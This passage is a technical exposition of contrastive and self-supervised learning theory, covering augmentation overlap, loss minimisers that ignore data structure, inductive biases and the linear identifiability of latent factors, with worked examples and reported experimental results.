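If strong augmentations confuse 90% of views before training and 20% afterwards, the score is 0.8/0.1 = 8. Weak augmentations that confuse 10% of views before training and none afterwards score only 1/0.9, or about 1.1, because there was little overlap for training to resolve. The confusion rate alone would be a poor guide because it includes links between classes as well as links within them, so it keeps rising with stronger augmentation even after accuracy has started to fall.

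A few unusual views can distort a score based on the farthest and nearest distances, so a generalised version uses averages or medians. Across CIFAR-10 encoders trained with different augmentations, this generalised score had a correlation of 0.954 with linear-probe accuracy. An earlier label-free score, based on how well a probe can predict an image's rotation, had a correlation of 0.905. The InfoNCE loss was almost useless for comparing encoders because it mostly stayed between 4.8 and 5.0 while accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. That fits the four-view example, where the graph without links had the lowest loss. The generalised score is therefore a good way to choose between augmentations on this dataset, but the correlation doesn't prove that overlap causes the accuracy.

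### How much do real views overlap?

Two images extremely rarely produce exactly the same view, so every measurement of overlap depends on how it defines "nearly the same view". *Augmentation Component Analysis* (2022) compared the distributions of views of different CIFAR-10 images. With three augmentations that each had a narrow range, most images didn't overlap with any others. Wider augmentations such as SimCLR's produced more overlap and better linear-probe accuracy. However, some encoders learn useful features even when there is almost no overlap, which the graph of overlapping views cannot explain.

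Views from different classes overlap more often than the early theories assumed. HaoChen and colleagues expected $\alpha$ to be exponentially small, since a husky and a Birman cat should hardly ever yield the same view. *How does Labeling Error Impact Contrastive Learning?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows four random crops of one dog photograph that look like a dog, a ship, fog and a blanket. The "ship" crop may match a crop from a real ship photograph, which would link the two classes. The black crops of the toy pictures link every shape to every other in the same way.

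Some error bounds allow for crops that change an image's label. The classification error then depends on an extra term, the spread of the mislabelled views around the average for the original class, which disappears only if crops never change the label. Weakening the augmentation reduces this term but also removes useful links between samples. Even the weak augmentation recommended in earlier work reportedly mislabelled a share of views too large to ignore.

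One remedy is to link samples with more data instead of stronger augmentation. Work from 2024 added many synthetic images from a generative model, which fill the gaps between real ones and connect the graph under weak augmentation. Chen, Chen and colleagues build on this work and also compress the original images by dropping their weaker components, which makes misleading crops rarer. Dropping too much disconnects the graph again, so they recommend compensating with a representation of moderate size, 512 or 1,024 numbers in their experiments.

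*A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)* (2026) applies the graph to training that hides part of each input instead of cropping or recolouring it. Two inputs overlap if they look the same once those parts are hidden. The second-largest eigenvalue falls as the hidden share approaches 100%, so the graph becomes better connected. As with crops, better connection helps only up to a point. In the four-view graph, the second eigenvalue corresponds to the split between cars and dogs, and if it fell to zero, a linear probe could no longer tell them apart.

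## Can an encoder minimise the loss and still ignore the structure of the data?

Chains of shared views can force an encoder to keep a class together. If no such chain connects two images, invariance doesn't constrain how their outputs relate, and the repulsion term pushes those outputs apart as it would for any other negative pair. An encoder can then reach the lowest possible loss while scrambling everything that the augmentations don't change.

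### How the data drop out of the loss

The proof by Calder and Lee that an exactly invariant encoder's loss depends only on the spread of its outputs takes just a few steps. Take the SimCLR loss for one anchor $z_i$ with positive $z_j$, and divide the denominator by the numerator:

$$\ell = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k}\exp\big((\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k) - \mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j))/\tau\big)\Big),$$

where the sum runs over the negatives.

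1. An exactly invariant encoder gives both views of a picture the same output, so $\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)=1$ for every picture.
2. All views of a negative also share one output, so the choice of augmentation no longer affects the loss.
3. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of outputs over all pictures, scaled to length 1. If we average over negatives instead of summing, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\rho}\,\log\Big(1 + 2\,\mathbb{E}_{z'\sim\rho}\,e^{(z\cdot z'-1)/\tau}\Big).$$

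The 2 is there because each negative picture has two views. The pictures no longer appear in the formula, so two encoders with the same $\rho$ have the same loss.

Suppose all pictures show centred hearts, and the only augmentation changes the hue. Half the hearts are between 10.0 and 10.1 pixels wide and half are between 30.0 and 30.1, which makes two very tight clusters. The outputs lie on a circle and the temperature is 0.5. These are the losses of four invariant encoders, in the limit of many negatives that Wang and Isola used:

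| What the encoder does | Loss | Best possible accuracy at telling small from large |
|---|---|---|
| Sends every heart to the same point | 0 | 50% |
| Sends small hearts to one point and large hearts to the opposite point | −0.68 | 100% |
| Spreads small hearts over one half of the circle and large hearts over the other | −1.18 | 100% |
| Spreads small hearts over the whole circle, and large hearts over the whole circle too | −1.18 | 50% |

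The last encoder's output goes once around the circle as the width increases from 10.0 to 10.1, and once more as it increases from 30.0 to 30.1. Each output is then equally likely to come from a small heart or a large one, so no classifier can tell the two sizes apart from the outputs. This encoder has the lowest possible loss, lower than that of the encoder that reproduces the two clusters most faithfully. The content and style theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the factors have no gaps and that the outputs fill a cube instead of a circle.

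Calder and Lee derive the same result for VICReg and BYOL. Once the encoder is invariant, the remaining terms of those losses also depend only on its outputs, so avoiding negative pairs doesn't solve the problem.

### A case where the augmentations look right

*Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the augmentations seem ideal. Each sample is a list of 50 numbers, all either 1 or −1, and its label is the sign of a weighted sum of the first ten. The augmentation leaves these ten unchanged and multiplies the other 40 by the same random number between 0 and 1.

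The augmentation multiplies the last 40 numbers by a positive number, which never changes their signs. An encoder that outputs those signs is therefore just as invariant as the expected one, which keeps the first ten numbers and drops the rest. The signs also identify the original sample exactly, so no two samples share a view.

Saunshi and colleagues compared encoders with 20 outputs on this data:

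| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy of a linear probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, by construction | 4.939 | 100 |
| Spurious, by construction | 4.939 | 50 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 5.039 | 74.1 |
| The same network, with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5 |
| Linear map | 5.134 | 99.5 |

Among the trained encoders, the linear map has the worst loss and the best accuracy. A linear map can't compute a sign, so its output would differ between views if it used any of the 40 shrinking numbers. The network with a hidden layer can approximate signs and partly relies on them. The weight penalty raised that network's accuracy by 15 points and barely changed its loss.

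The problem is general. Take any encoder for $N$ pictures that share no views, with half the pictures in each of two classes. Saunshi and colleagues first replace the outputs for a picture's views with their average, which never raises the loss. Then they shuffle the outputs among the pictures. The loss stays the same, because it weights all pairs of pictures equally. Finally, they count. A linear classifier on $d$ outputs can divide $N$ points in only a limited number of ways, far fewer than the number of ways to assign the labels. Some shuffle must therefore leave every linear probe with an error of at least

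$$\frac12 - O\left(\sqrt{\frac{d\log N}{N}}\right).$$

With 128 outputs, their proof gives an error of at least 38% for 50,000 pictures and 47% for a million. A guarantee based only on the augmentations and the value of the loss must also hold for the shuffled encoder, so it can establish almost nothing without overlap.

### Similar loss, different accuracy

Experiments can test how close real augmentations come to this situation. Saunshi and colleagues trained a network to take a SimCLR view and identify which of 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of one class it came from. The network was right more than 99.5% of the time on new views. This doesn't refute HaoChen and colleagues' augmentation graph guarantee, because their graph contains every possible picture, not just these 5,000. But that guarantee also assumes a network of limited complexity, so it too depends on the choice of encoder.

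Saunshi and colleagues then trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with the same augmentations. One was a ResNet, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image. The others were a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which cut the image into patches and combine information across all of them. With the full set of SimCLR augmentations, the three networks reached similar accuracy at similar loss. When the researchers removed cropping, and then flipping as well, their results diverged.

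The encoders differed most when the researchers replaced 16 of the 1,024 pixels in every view with "hash pixels", a code computed from the original picture. All views of one picture then carried the same code, and no two pictures shared a view. The transformer and the Mixer reached a much lower loss than the ResNet, but their accuracy was close to random guessing. The ResNet ignored the code and classified about as well as before.

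Strong augmentations don't exclude bad encoders either. With the full SimCLR set, Saunshi and colleagues subtracted each class's average output before computing the loss, which removed any incentive to separate classes linearly. A slightly modified ResNet trained this way still reached a low loss, but its accuracy was poor. This shows that such a network can learn a bad encoder, but finding one took class labels and a deliberate search, so the result gives no reason to expect the same from ordinary training.

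The same pattern appeared in text, in experiments on news articles from four topics. A model that averages one vector per word classified the articles with about 90% accuracy under all four kinds of augmentation tested, despite a somewhat higher loss than the other models. When the views were random halves of an article, a transformer and a recurrent network both had low loss but failed at the classification. Both did well once the full article could also serve as a view, even though this makes shared views less likely.

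These experiments used small models in 2022, but more recent work still distinguishes between what the loss favours and what training produces. *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) builds on an earlier proof that, as the number of classes grows, the contrastive loss approaches a supervised loss that uses labels to omit same-class negatives. It tests whether models trained on the two losses stay similar. In one comparison, their weights moved in directions 85.7° apart, almost perpendicular, while their representations agreed much more closely. The agreement between representations therefore depends on training and doesn't follow from the similarity of the losses alone.

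### Encoders that can't represent every split

The shuffled encoder is possible only if the network can compute it. In *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, HaoChen and Ma (2022) used this constraint to derive a guarantee for a version of the spectral contrastive loss, based on which clusters a given family of functions can separate.

For a set $S$ of views and a function $g$ with one output, they define

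$$Q_S(g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,(g(x)-g(x^+))^2 \ \text{ over positive pairs in } S}{\mathbb{E}\,(g(x)-g(x'))^2 \ \text{ over random pairs in } S}.$$

If $S$ has two halves with no links between them, and $g$ takes a different constant value on each, the ratio is zero, so $g$ splits $S$ without separating a single positive pair. HaoChen and Ma allow such halves to exist. They require only that no linear function of the network's outputs can achieve a ratio below some $\beta > 0$ on any cluster. They also assume that the network can give each of the $m$ clusters its own output, that a positive pair falls into different clusters with probability at most $\alpha$, and that labels are constant within clusters. With exactly $m$ outputs, the squared error of the best linear probe is then at most

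$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\cdot\frac{P_{\max}}{P_{\min}-\alpha},$$

where $P_{\max}$ and $P_{\min}$ are the shares of the data in the largest and smallest clusters. For ten equal clusters with $\alpha=0.001$ and $\beta=0.1$, this is about 0.01.

Restricting the encoder to linear functions can greatly reduce the number of outputs it needs. In a variant of the 50-number example, a linear encoder that minimises the loss needs only ten outputs to guarantee that it solves the task when the label is one of the first ten numbers. If the encoder can be any function, then for every number of outputs up to $2^{49}$, or about 560 trillion, some encoder minimises the loss but fails the task completely.

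A limit on steepness has a similar effect on the two clusters of hearts, because it stops the encoder from magnifying small differences within a cluster. To wrap each cluster around the circle, an encoder must move its output by about 63 units per pixel of width. HaoChen and Ma show that minimising their loss with two outputs preserves the clusters if the encoder's output can change only as fast as it must to keep them apart, which here is about 0.1 units per pixel. With width as the only input, their bound on the probe's squared error is 0.0008.

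HaoChen and Ma also tested whether real networks are limited in this way. They trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 to find the best division into $m$ clusters, and measured roughly how many positive pairs crossed between clusters. Between ten clusters and 300, the score rose from 0.053 to 0.459 for a 101-layer ResNet and from 0.072 to 0.389 for a vision transformer. The networks could therefore divide the images into ten clusters, the number of classes in CIFAR-10, but did badly at 300. They call this a crude check, because there might be a good division into 300 clusters that training didn't find.

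The theorem also requires the number of outputs to match the number of clusters. With more outputs than clusters, the encoder may fill the extra dimensions with the wrong features and leave out some of the right ones. Standard encoders have 2,048 outputs, and HaoChen and Ma leave that case open.

### Preserving clusters without shared views

Parulekar, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *InfoNCE Loss Provably Learns Cluster-Preserving Representations*, proved a similar result for InfoNCE itself, with any number of negatives. Each of their encoder's $d$ outputs is a yes-or-no classifier, so every picture lands on one of the $2^d$ corners of a cube. They make three main assumptions:

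- Any available classifier that splits a cluster also separates some picture from one of its own views. They call such augmentations intertwined.
- Some available encoder keeps every cluster together and spreads the pictures evenly over the corners.
- The temperature is low enough.

Under these conditions, an encoder minimises InfoNCE if and only if it keeps every cluster together and spreads the pictures evenly. This holds even if no two pictures share a view.

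The proof starts from the conclusion of Calder and Lee's argument, that among exactly invariant encoders the loss depends only on the distribution over corners. Parulekar and colleagues consider repeatedly flipping a randomly chosen output of each picture half the time, which gradually blurs the distribution, and show that every step lowers the loss until the distribution is even. Encoders that split clusters might still reduce the loss from repulsion, but by the first assumption they must also separate some positive pairs, and at a low temperature this raises the loss by more than the repulsion lowers it.

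The guarantee no longer holds if the encoder can use every possible classifier. Parulekar and colleagues construct a case where an encoder minimises the loss but even the best classifier is wrong half the time.

The hash pixels violate the first assumption, because a network that can read the code can split the dogs in two without separating any picture from its views. It is unknown whether this assumption holds for ordinary photographs and a given architecture. The second assumption is unrealistic because it requires the clusters to divide evenly among the corners, which for SimCLR's 128 outputs would mean at least $2^{128}$ clusters. For data where no encoder meets the second assumption, Parulekar and colleagues prove a weaker result that needs enough negatives and a stronger version of the first assumption. Under those conditions, no encoder that minimises the loss can both spread its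 outputs almost evenly and split clusters.

### What gradient descent contributes

Even when a network is able to represent a scrambled encoder, training may not lead there. Calder and Lee studied how the outputs move during training. If $z_i$ is the output for sample $i$ of $n$, then for very small training steps

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = -\frac1n\sum_{j} K_{ij}\,\nabla L(z_j).$$

$K_{ij}$ measures how far a change of weights that moves the output for sample $j$ also moves the output for sample $i$. If we could move each output separately, without a network, every sample would respond only to its own gradient. In a network, all the samples share the weights. For a very wide network with one hidden layer,

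$$K_{ij} = (x_i\cdot x_j)\left(\frac12 - \frac{\theta_{ij}}{2\pi}\right),$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the two inputs. For inputs of length 1, $K_{ij}$ is 0.5 if they are identical, 0.465 if they are 10° apart, and 0 if they are perpendicular. Similar inputs therefore drag each other along. If the data form tight, mutually perpendicular clusters, Calder and Lee prove that all the samples in a cluster receive nearly the same push, in proportion to the cluster's share of the data. Very small clusters may get too little push to emerge.

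Calder and Lee illustrated this with four clusters of points in two dimensions, starting from random outputs that ignored the clusters. With a network, the clusters were visible in the outputs after 15 training steps, and the outputs had settled by step 200. A four-layer network gave similar results. Without a network, the outputs spread evenly over the circle, and the clusters never appeared. The analysis shows that clusters can last for much of training, but not that they last indefinitely, and they describe it as preliminary.

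Training also favours strong directions, as Jing and colleagues found in linear networks. AIhub's *On the stepwise nature of self supervised learning* (2023) describes a linear model trained with the Barlow Twins loss on a small sample of CIFAR-10. The loss fell in steps, and the outputs gained one direction at a time, starting with the patterns that had the largest eigenvalues. A model that stops training early therefore keeps the strongest patterns, whether or not a model that fully minimised the loss would.

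The formula for $K_{ij}$ measures similarity between raw pixels, which limits its use for photographs. Calder and Lee's plots show that pixel distances separate the classes of handwritten digits reasonably well but reveal little about the classes in CIFAR-10, where SimCLR still finds clear clusters. A fully connected network's tendency to treat images with similar pixels alike can't explain those clusters. The filters of a convolutional network, which respond to the same pattern wherever it appears, are a more plausible explanation, and the fact that the ResNet ignores hash pixels supports it.

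This weakens step 3 of the geometric explanation, the claim that invariance leaves the structure that matters. Augmentations determine which directions of the manifold the encoder flattens and which pictures are linked through shared views. Where pictures are not linked, the architecture and the optimiser determine whether nearby ones stay close or end up far apart. Part of the neighbourhood structure that researchers credit to invariance therefore comes from the network, and the same augmentations can reveal it with one architecture and lose it with another. In their 2026 experiments, Zaliaduonis and colleagues found that when positive pairs vary too little, contrastive training fails to recover the latent geometry at any dataset size unless the architecture or the output space restricts the encoder.

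## When does training recover the hidden factors behind the data?

Linear identifiability is the guarantee that every encoder with the lowest possible loss captures the manifold in the coordinate sense, up to a linear map. Several proofs exist, and all depend on how the two views of a positive pair differ.

### Distances from graded closeness

Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved linear identifiability for InfoNCE. In their model, the latent factors $z$ of a sample are a point on a sphere, every point is equally likely, and an invertible function $g$ turns the point into an observation $x = g(z)$. The positive partner $\tilde z$ follows the distribution

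$$p(\tilde z\mid z) = \frac{e^{\kappa\, z\cdot\tilde z}}{C},$$

so it can land anywhere on the sphere but usually lands near $z$. A larger $\kappa$ keeps it closer.

Write $h(z) = f(g(z))$ for the encoder's output, scaled to length 1. The similarities between outputs define a second distribution over partners, in which $\tilde z$ has a probability proportional to $e^{h(z)\cdot h(\tilde z)/\tau}$. As the number of negatives grows, InfoNCE approaches the cross-entropy between the two distributions, plus a constant. Cross-entropy measures how badly one distribution predicts samples from another, and it is lowest when the two are equal. Taking logarithms, equality means that

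$$\kappa\, z\cdot\tilde z - \log C = \frac{h(z)\cdot h(\tilde z)}{\tau} - \log C_h(z)$$

for all $z$ and $\tilde z$, where $C_h(z)$ makes the second distribution add up to 1. If $\kappa = 1/\tau$, setting $\tilde z = z$ shows that the two constants are the same, which leaves $z\cdot\tilde z = h(z)\cdot h(\tilde z)$. The encoder therefore preserves the angle between every two points. Only rotations and reflections do that, so the output is a rotated or reflected copy of the latent factors.

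Suppose the only factor is the hue of the heart, a point on the colour wheel, with $\kappa = 2$ and $\tau = 0.5$. A partner is 2.7 times as likely to have the anchor's hue as one 60° away, and 55 times as likely to have it as the opposite hue. To reproduce the first ratio, the encoder must give hues 60° apart a similarity of 0.5, which is the cosine of 60°. So how often two hues occur together determines how far apart the encoder must place them.

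An exactly invariant encoder would merge all the hues into one point, erasing the distances between them. As the number of negative examples goes to infinity, its loss approaches 0, while the encoder that arranges the hues faithfully on a circle approaches a lower loss of −0.57.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the theorem in 2021 on ten simulated factors, which a random invertible network mixed into observations. A linear regression predicted the factors with an $R^2$ of 0.67 from the observations, 0.994 from the contrastive encoder's output, and 0.997 from the output of a network trained with the true factors as labels. The contrastive encoder's $R^2$ stayed above 0.98 when the positive partners followed other bell-shaped distributions or the factors were unevenly spread. It dropped sharply once the factors overall were more concentrated than the positive partners were around their anchor,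 because a positive partner was then no closer to the anchor than a negative.

### The diversity condition

The proof requires that an anchor's positive partner can fall anywhere in the latent space. Zaliaduonis and colleagues call the general form of this requirement the diversity condition. Under this condition, for almost every anchor, positive partners must have some chance of falling in every region of the latent space that the data occupy. Standard augmentations violate it by design, since cropping or recolouring a heart doesn't turn it into a square.

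To show what goes wrong, they split the factors into a part $u$ that both views share and a part $v$ that varies. They then consider the map

$$h_\lambda(u, v) = \frac{(u, \lambda v)}{\lVert (u, \lambda v)\rVert},$$

with $\lambda$ slightly below 1. It shrinks the varying factors a little and rescales the result to length 1. Since positive partners agree on $u$, this brings them closer together. For example, take $u = 0.6$ and two partners whose $v$ parts have length 0.8 and are perpendicular. Their similarity is 0.36 under the faithful map and 0.41 with $\lambda = 0.9$.

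The shrinkage also makes the outputs cover the sphere less evenly. The faithful map covers it perfectly evenly, which is optimal for uniformity, so small departures from it worsen uniformity very little. Halving the shrinkage roughly halves the gain from alignment but cuts the uniformity penalty to about a quarter, so the gain exceeds the penalty when the shrinkage is small enough. The distorted map then has a lower loss than any rotation, so the faithful map is no longer the optimum and a larger network can't remove the distortion.

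In their simulations, the factors were a point on an ordinary sphere, and five different processes turned it into an observation. The encoder was a fully connected network. To violate the condition, the researchers gave both members of each positive pair the same first coordinate. These are the $R^2$ scores for linear recovery:

| How the observation arises | Condition holds | Condition fails | Fails, with corrected loss | Fails, with matched architecture |
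|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors left unchanged | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Linear map | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Random invertible network | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.60 | not available |
| Separate rotation of each patch | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Spiral twist | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the network could have succeeded by copying its input, but it scored only 0.06. The distortion in the proof is too mild to explain that. A more likely cause is the shortcut that Calder and Lee's argument allows. Each value of the fixed coordinate gives a ring of points, and no positive pair links one ring to another, so an encoder can collapse each ring to a point and arrange those points in any order.

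The corrected loss compares each anchor only with negatives that share its fixed factors. Rotations then minimise the loss again, but so do other maps, which explains the scores near 0.6. The matched architectures did much better, but the experimenters had designed each one to invert the process that made the observations. No one has such an inverse for photographs. The last column therefore shows that a strong enough inductive bias can replace diversity, but not that a standard image network has such a bias.

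Zaliaduonis and colleagues looked for the same pattern in photographs by training a ResNet, a vision transformer and a fully connected network, each with about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. Every architecture was most accurate with the full set of augmentations. The ResNet did best, followed by the transformer and then the fully connected network, and the gap between them widened without cropping. These results agree with the theory but support it only weakly, because CIFAR-10 doesn't record the true factors and linear-probe accuracy on ten classes doesn't measure whether a network recovered them. Zaliaduonis and colleagues treat the experiment only as a sanity check.

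### Factors that never change

The content and style theorem is consistent with these results. It guarantees recovery of exactly the factors that never change, but only up to an invertible warp. The diversity condition is for recovering every factor, including those that vary, with distances intact. Under both results, if $u$ never changes, the encoder can keep $u$ but the loss doesn't determine the distances between its values. *SplitJEPA* (2026) also treats recovery up to a linear map and the separation of invariant from varying factors as two different problems.

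Pairs in which the heart's size never differs carry no information about which sizes are close to each other. The pairs determine the size and its scale only if the size differs slightly within pairs.

### Gaussian factors

InfoNCE typically spreads its outputs over a sphere, but other losses spread theirs differently. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) combines an alignment term with SIGReg, a penalty that pushes outputs towards a Gaussian. SIGReg projects the outputs onto many random lines and tests whether each projection looks like a one-dimensional Gaussian with the same spread. This penalty alone prevents collapse, without negative pairs or a slowly changing copy of the network.

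The target is the feature distribution expected to work best for unknown later tasks. A linear probe's weights become less reliable if the features vary much more in some directions than in others. For predictors based on nearby samples, the Gaussian was found to give the smallest bias. A large vision transformer trained with this target reached 79% linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved that the same recipe recovers latent factors if those factors are themselves Gaussian. They assume $N$ independent factors with mean 0 and variance 1, and a second view

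$$z' = \rho z + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. Among all encoders whose outputs are exactly Gaussian, the average squared distance between positive pairs is at least $2(1-\rho)N$, and only rotations and reflections of the true factors reach this minimum.

The key step compares the cost of straight and curved features. An output with mean 0 and variance 1 costs

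$$\mathbb{E}\,(h(z') - h(z))^2 = 2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,[h(z')\,h(z)].$$

Let $\rho = 0.9$. The linear feature $z$ has correlation 0.9 with itself across views, so it costs 0.20. Now take the quadratic feature $(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$, which also has mean 0 and variance 1. Given $z$, the second view has mean $\rho z$ and variance $1-\rho^2$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\,[z'^2 - 1 \mid z] = \rho^2z^2 + (1-\rho^2) - 1 = \rho^2(z^2-1).$$

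The correlation is therefore $\rho^2 = 0.81$, and the loss is 0.38. A feature that gets half its variance from a linear term and half from a quadratic term has correlation $0.5\times0.9 + 0.5\times0.81 = 0.855$ and a loss of 0.29.

The same pattern holds for higher powers, because any function of Gaussian variables splits into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, and the part of degree $d$ has correlation $\rho^d$. Any nonlinear part raises the loss, so the best encoder is linear. The outputs must also be uncorrelated and have equal variance, which makes the linear map a rotation or reflection. The argument relies only on these two properties of the outputs, not their full Gaussian shape, and VICReg's penalties encourage both.

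At $\rho = 1$, both views share the factor exactly, so every power of the factor has zero loss. The loss is then no lower for the factor than for a warped version of it, so the problem that the diversity condition describes for InfoNCE also appears here.

Training never reaches the exact minimum, but a loss close to it still recovers the factors approximately. If the outputs are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the loss exceeds its minimum by $\delta$, the squared distance between the outputs and some rotation of the factors is at most $D + D^2$, where $D = \delta/(2\rho(1-\rho))$. For $\rho = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.009$, this bound is 0.0525.

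### Only Gaussian ones

Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse. If the factors are independent, both views have the same distribution, and the second view is a function of the first plus independent noise, then every optimal encoder is linear only when the factors are Gaussian.

To see why, let $p$ be the density of one factor. When views differ by many small random steps, the feature $\varphi$ that changes least between them solves

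$$\varphi'' + (\log p)'\,\varphi' = -\lambda\varphi$$

for the smallest positive $\lambda$. If $\varphi(z) = z$ is to be the solution, then $(\log p)' = -\lambda z$. Integrating gives a $\log p$ that falls with the square of $z$, which is a Gaussian.

The violation can be minor in practice. Suppose the size $z$ of the heart is uniform between 0 and 1, and each view changes it by small steps that bounce off the two limits. The equation becomes $\varphi'' = -\lambda\varphi$ with zero slope at the ends, and the solution is $\cos(\pi z)$. This output isn't linear in size because it compresses the differences among very small hearts and among very large ones. A linear probe on it would still explain 98.6% of the variation in size.

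Larger violations of the assumptions make recovery worse. Klindt and colleagues trained an encoder on pictures of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they sampled the joint angles from a Gaussian and made the two views highly correlated, $R^2$ was 0.95. When they took the pairs of views from the arm's movements under a trained controller, $R^2$ never exceeded 0.50. Those movements violated several assumptions, since the angles weren't Gaussian and one joint moved faster than the other.

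In simulations by Klindt and colleagues with Gaussian factors, SIGReg and VICReg kept $R^2$ above 0.999 for up to 2,048 factors. With 4,096 factors, SIGReg's $R^2$ fell to 0.66 at a batch size of 256 but recovered to 0.999 at 1,024. InfoNCE did worse with 64 or more factors, which they attribute to a fixed distance scale in their version of the loss. When the encoder had only four outputs for eight factors, it kept a four-dimensional part of the latent space almost intact and dropped the rest, instead of encoding all eight imprecisely.

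### A test on photographs

The factors behind photographs are unknown, so Klindt and colleagues tested a consequence of the theory. If training recovers the factors, linear probes should read properties such as pose, background and colour from the learned representations. ImageNet-X provides human annotations of such properties for ImageNet photographs. The table shows the probes' average accuracy over the nine properties with more than 1,000 balanced examples, where chance is 50%.

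| Encoder | Training images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | ImageNet | 67.7 |
| DINOv2 | A much larger collection | 65.6 |
| DINOv3 | A much larger collection | 64.5 |
| iBOT | ImageNet | 62.8 |
| DINO | ImageNet | 58.9 |
| Untrained network | None | 54.5 |
| Raw pixels | None | 53.3 |

LeJEPA scored highest on eight of the nine properties, but a linear probe on its features reached only 60.5% accuracy for pose and 59.4% for background. Noisy annotations may explain part of these low scores. A nonlinear probe gained at most three points on any of the encoders, so the test can't show that LeJEPA's features are more linear than the others. The probes also took 64 numbers per picture as input, but these were the projector's output for LeJEPA and the main directions of variation for the other encoders, so the scores aren't fully comparable.

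### Factors that wrap around

Some factors, such as hue and the angle of a joint, are circular, so they can't be Gaussian. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory of Klindt and colleagues to factors on curved manifolds. It generates positive pairs by moving a point randomly along the manifold, and it pushes the encoder's outputs towards the factors' distribution. The encoder then recovers the factors up to a rotation or reflection if the manifold's coordinates change less between views than any nonlinear feature does.

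A uniform distribution on a sphere also meets this condition, so the Gaussian is no longer the only distribution that does once factors can lie on curved spaces. The sphere penalises nonlinear features more than the Gaussian does. With a correlation of 0.9 between views, the smallest penalty for a nonlinear feature is 0.38 in the Gaussian case and 0.54 on an ordinary sphere, while the penalty for a linear feature is 0.20 in both. The sphere's advantage shrinks as the number of dimensions grows.

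The researchers tested three sets of rendered images, each with two degrees of freedom: a robot that slides to a Gaussian position, an object seen from a random direction on a sphere, and an arm with two rotating joints. Two independent angles form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. They trained an encoder on each set with each of three target distributions and measured linear recovery by $R^2$:

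| Latent factors | Gaussian target | Spherical target | Torus target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian position | 0.995 | 0.909 | 0.606 |
| Viewing direction on a sphere | 0.669 | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| Two joint angles on a torus | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.996 in half the runs |

The matched target did best in every row. The researchers used the true factors to choose the penalty weight for each combination, which if anything favoured the mismatched targets.

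The result was 0.493 because the Gaussian target had only two dimensions, while a torus has four linear coordinates, the sine and cosine of each angle. A linear function of those four coordinates predicted the outputs with an $R^2$ of 0.986, but the outputs could hold only half of the coordinates. Adding dimensions narrows the gap with the matched target but doesn't close it. In a simulation with 128 degrees of freedom on a product of two spheres, the matched target reached 0.967, a Gaussian with enough dimensions to hold every coordinate reached 0.795, and a smaller Gaussian reached 0.747.

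Optimisation can fail even with the matched target. On the torus, only five of ten runs with that target succeeded, and the other five averaged 0.597. Nicollier and colleagues suspect that the failed runs learned one angle and missed the other. The failed runs also had a clearly higher alignment loss, 0.093 against 0.052, so a user could have spotted the failure without knowing the true angles. However, choosing the matched target requires knowing the shape of the latent space, which nobody knows for photographs.

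### From a rotation to single factors

Recovery up to a rotation is weaker than recovery in the stricter coordinate sense, where each output holds a single factor. If one output combines the heart's position with its size, adjusting that output to move the heart also resizes it. Rotating a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction leaves it unchanged, so no test of the output distribution can find the right rotation.

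Zimmermann and colleagues had already shown that a suitable contrastive loss recovers the individual factors, apart from their order, sign and scale, if the difference between the views follows a distribution that isn't symmetric under rotation. Independent Laplace noise on each factor is one example. Gaussian factors with Gaussian noise lack that asymmetry.

*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the observations to choose a rotation. Each factor has a footprint, the set of observed variables that it ever affects. Suppose one factor affects two variables and another affects a third, which makes three links between factors and variables. If a rotation mixes the two factors equally, each mixture affects all three variables, and the number of links rises to six. The method therefore searches for the rotation with the fewest links.

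Zheng and colleagues proved that this recovers every factor up to order and sign if the encoder already recovers the factors up to a rotation, no two factors have the same footprint, and the effects of different factors don't cancel out. One footprint may overlap or contain another. In practice, the method estimates the links by fitting small linear regressions from the representation to the observations around selected samples. It then minimises the sum of the absolute effects, which is easier to optimise than the number of links. The encoder needs no further training.

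On simulated data, the method recovered nearly every factor when the factors' footprints differed, even by a single variable. When two factors had identical footprints, it found the plane containing them but couldn't separate them, as the theory predicts. For encoders trained on rendered images, it did as well as a rotation fitted with the true factors as labels. Zheng and colleagues have tested it only on simulated and rendered data.

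Raw pixels may often violate the footprint condition. If the coloured object can appear anywhere in the frame, changing its horizontal position, vertical position, size or hue can change any pixel, so all four factors have the same footprint. The theorem then gives no guarantee unless someone first converts the pictures into variables that the factors affect differently.

### How close real augmentations come

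The theorems above assume that positive pairs change every factor to a similar degree, but real augmentations change some factors drastically, others slightly and some not at all. Suppose two Gaussian factors have correlations of 0.99 and 0.5 between views. The linear feature of the second factor adds 1.0 to the loss. Polynomial features of the first factor add less than that up to degree 68, because $0.99^{68}$ is still above 0.5. If the loss requires only that outputs be uncorrelated, an encoder can therefore fill 68 outputs with polynomials of the first factor before it represents the second at all.

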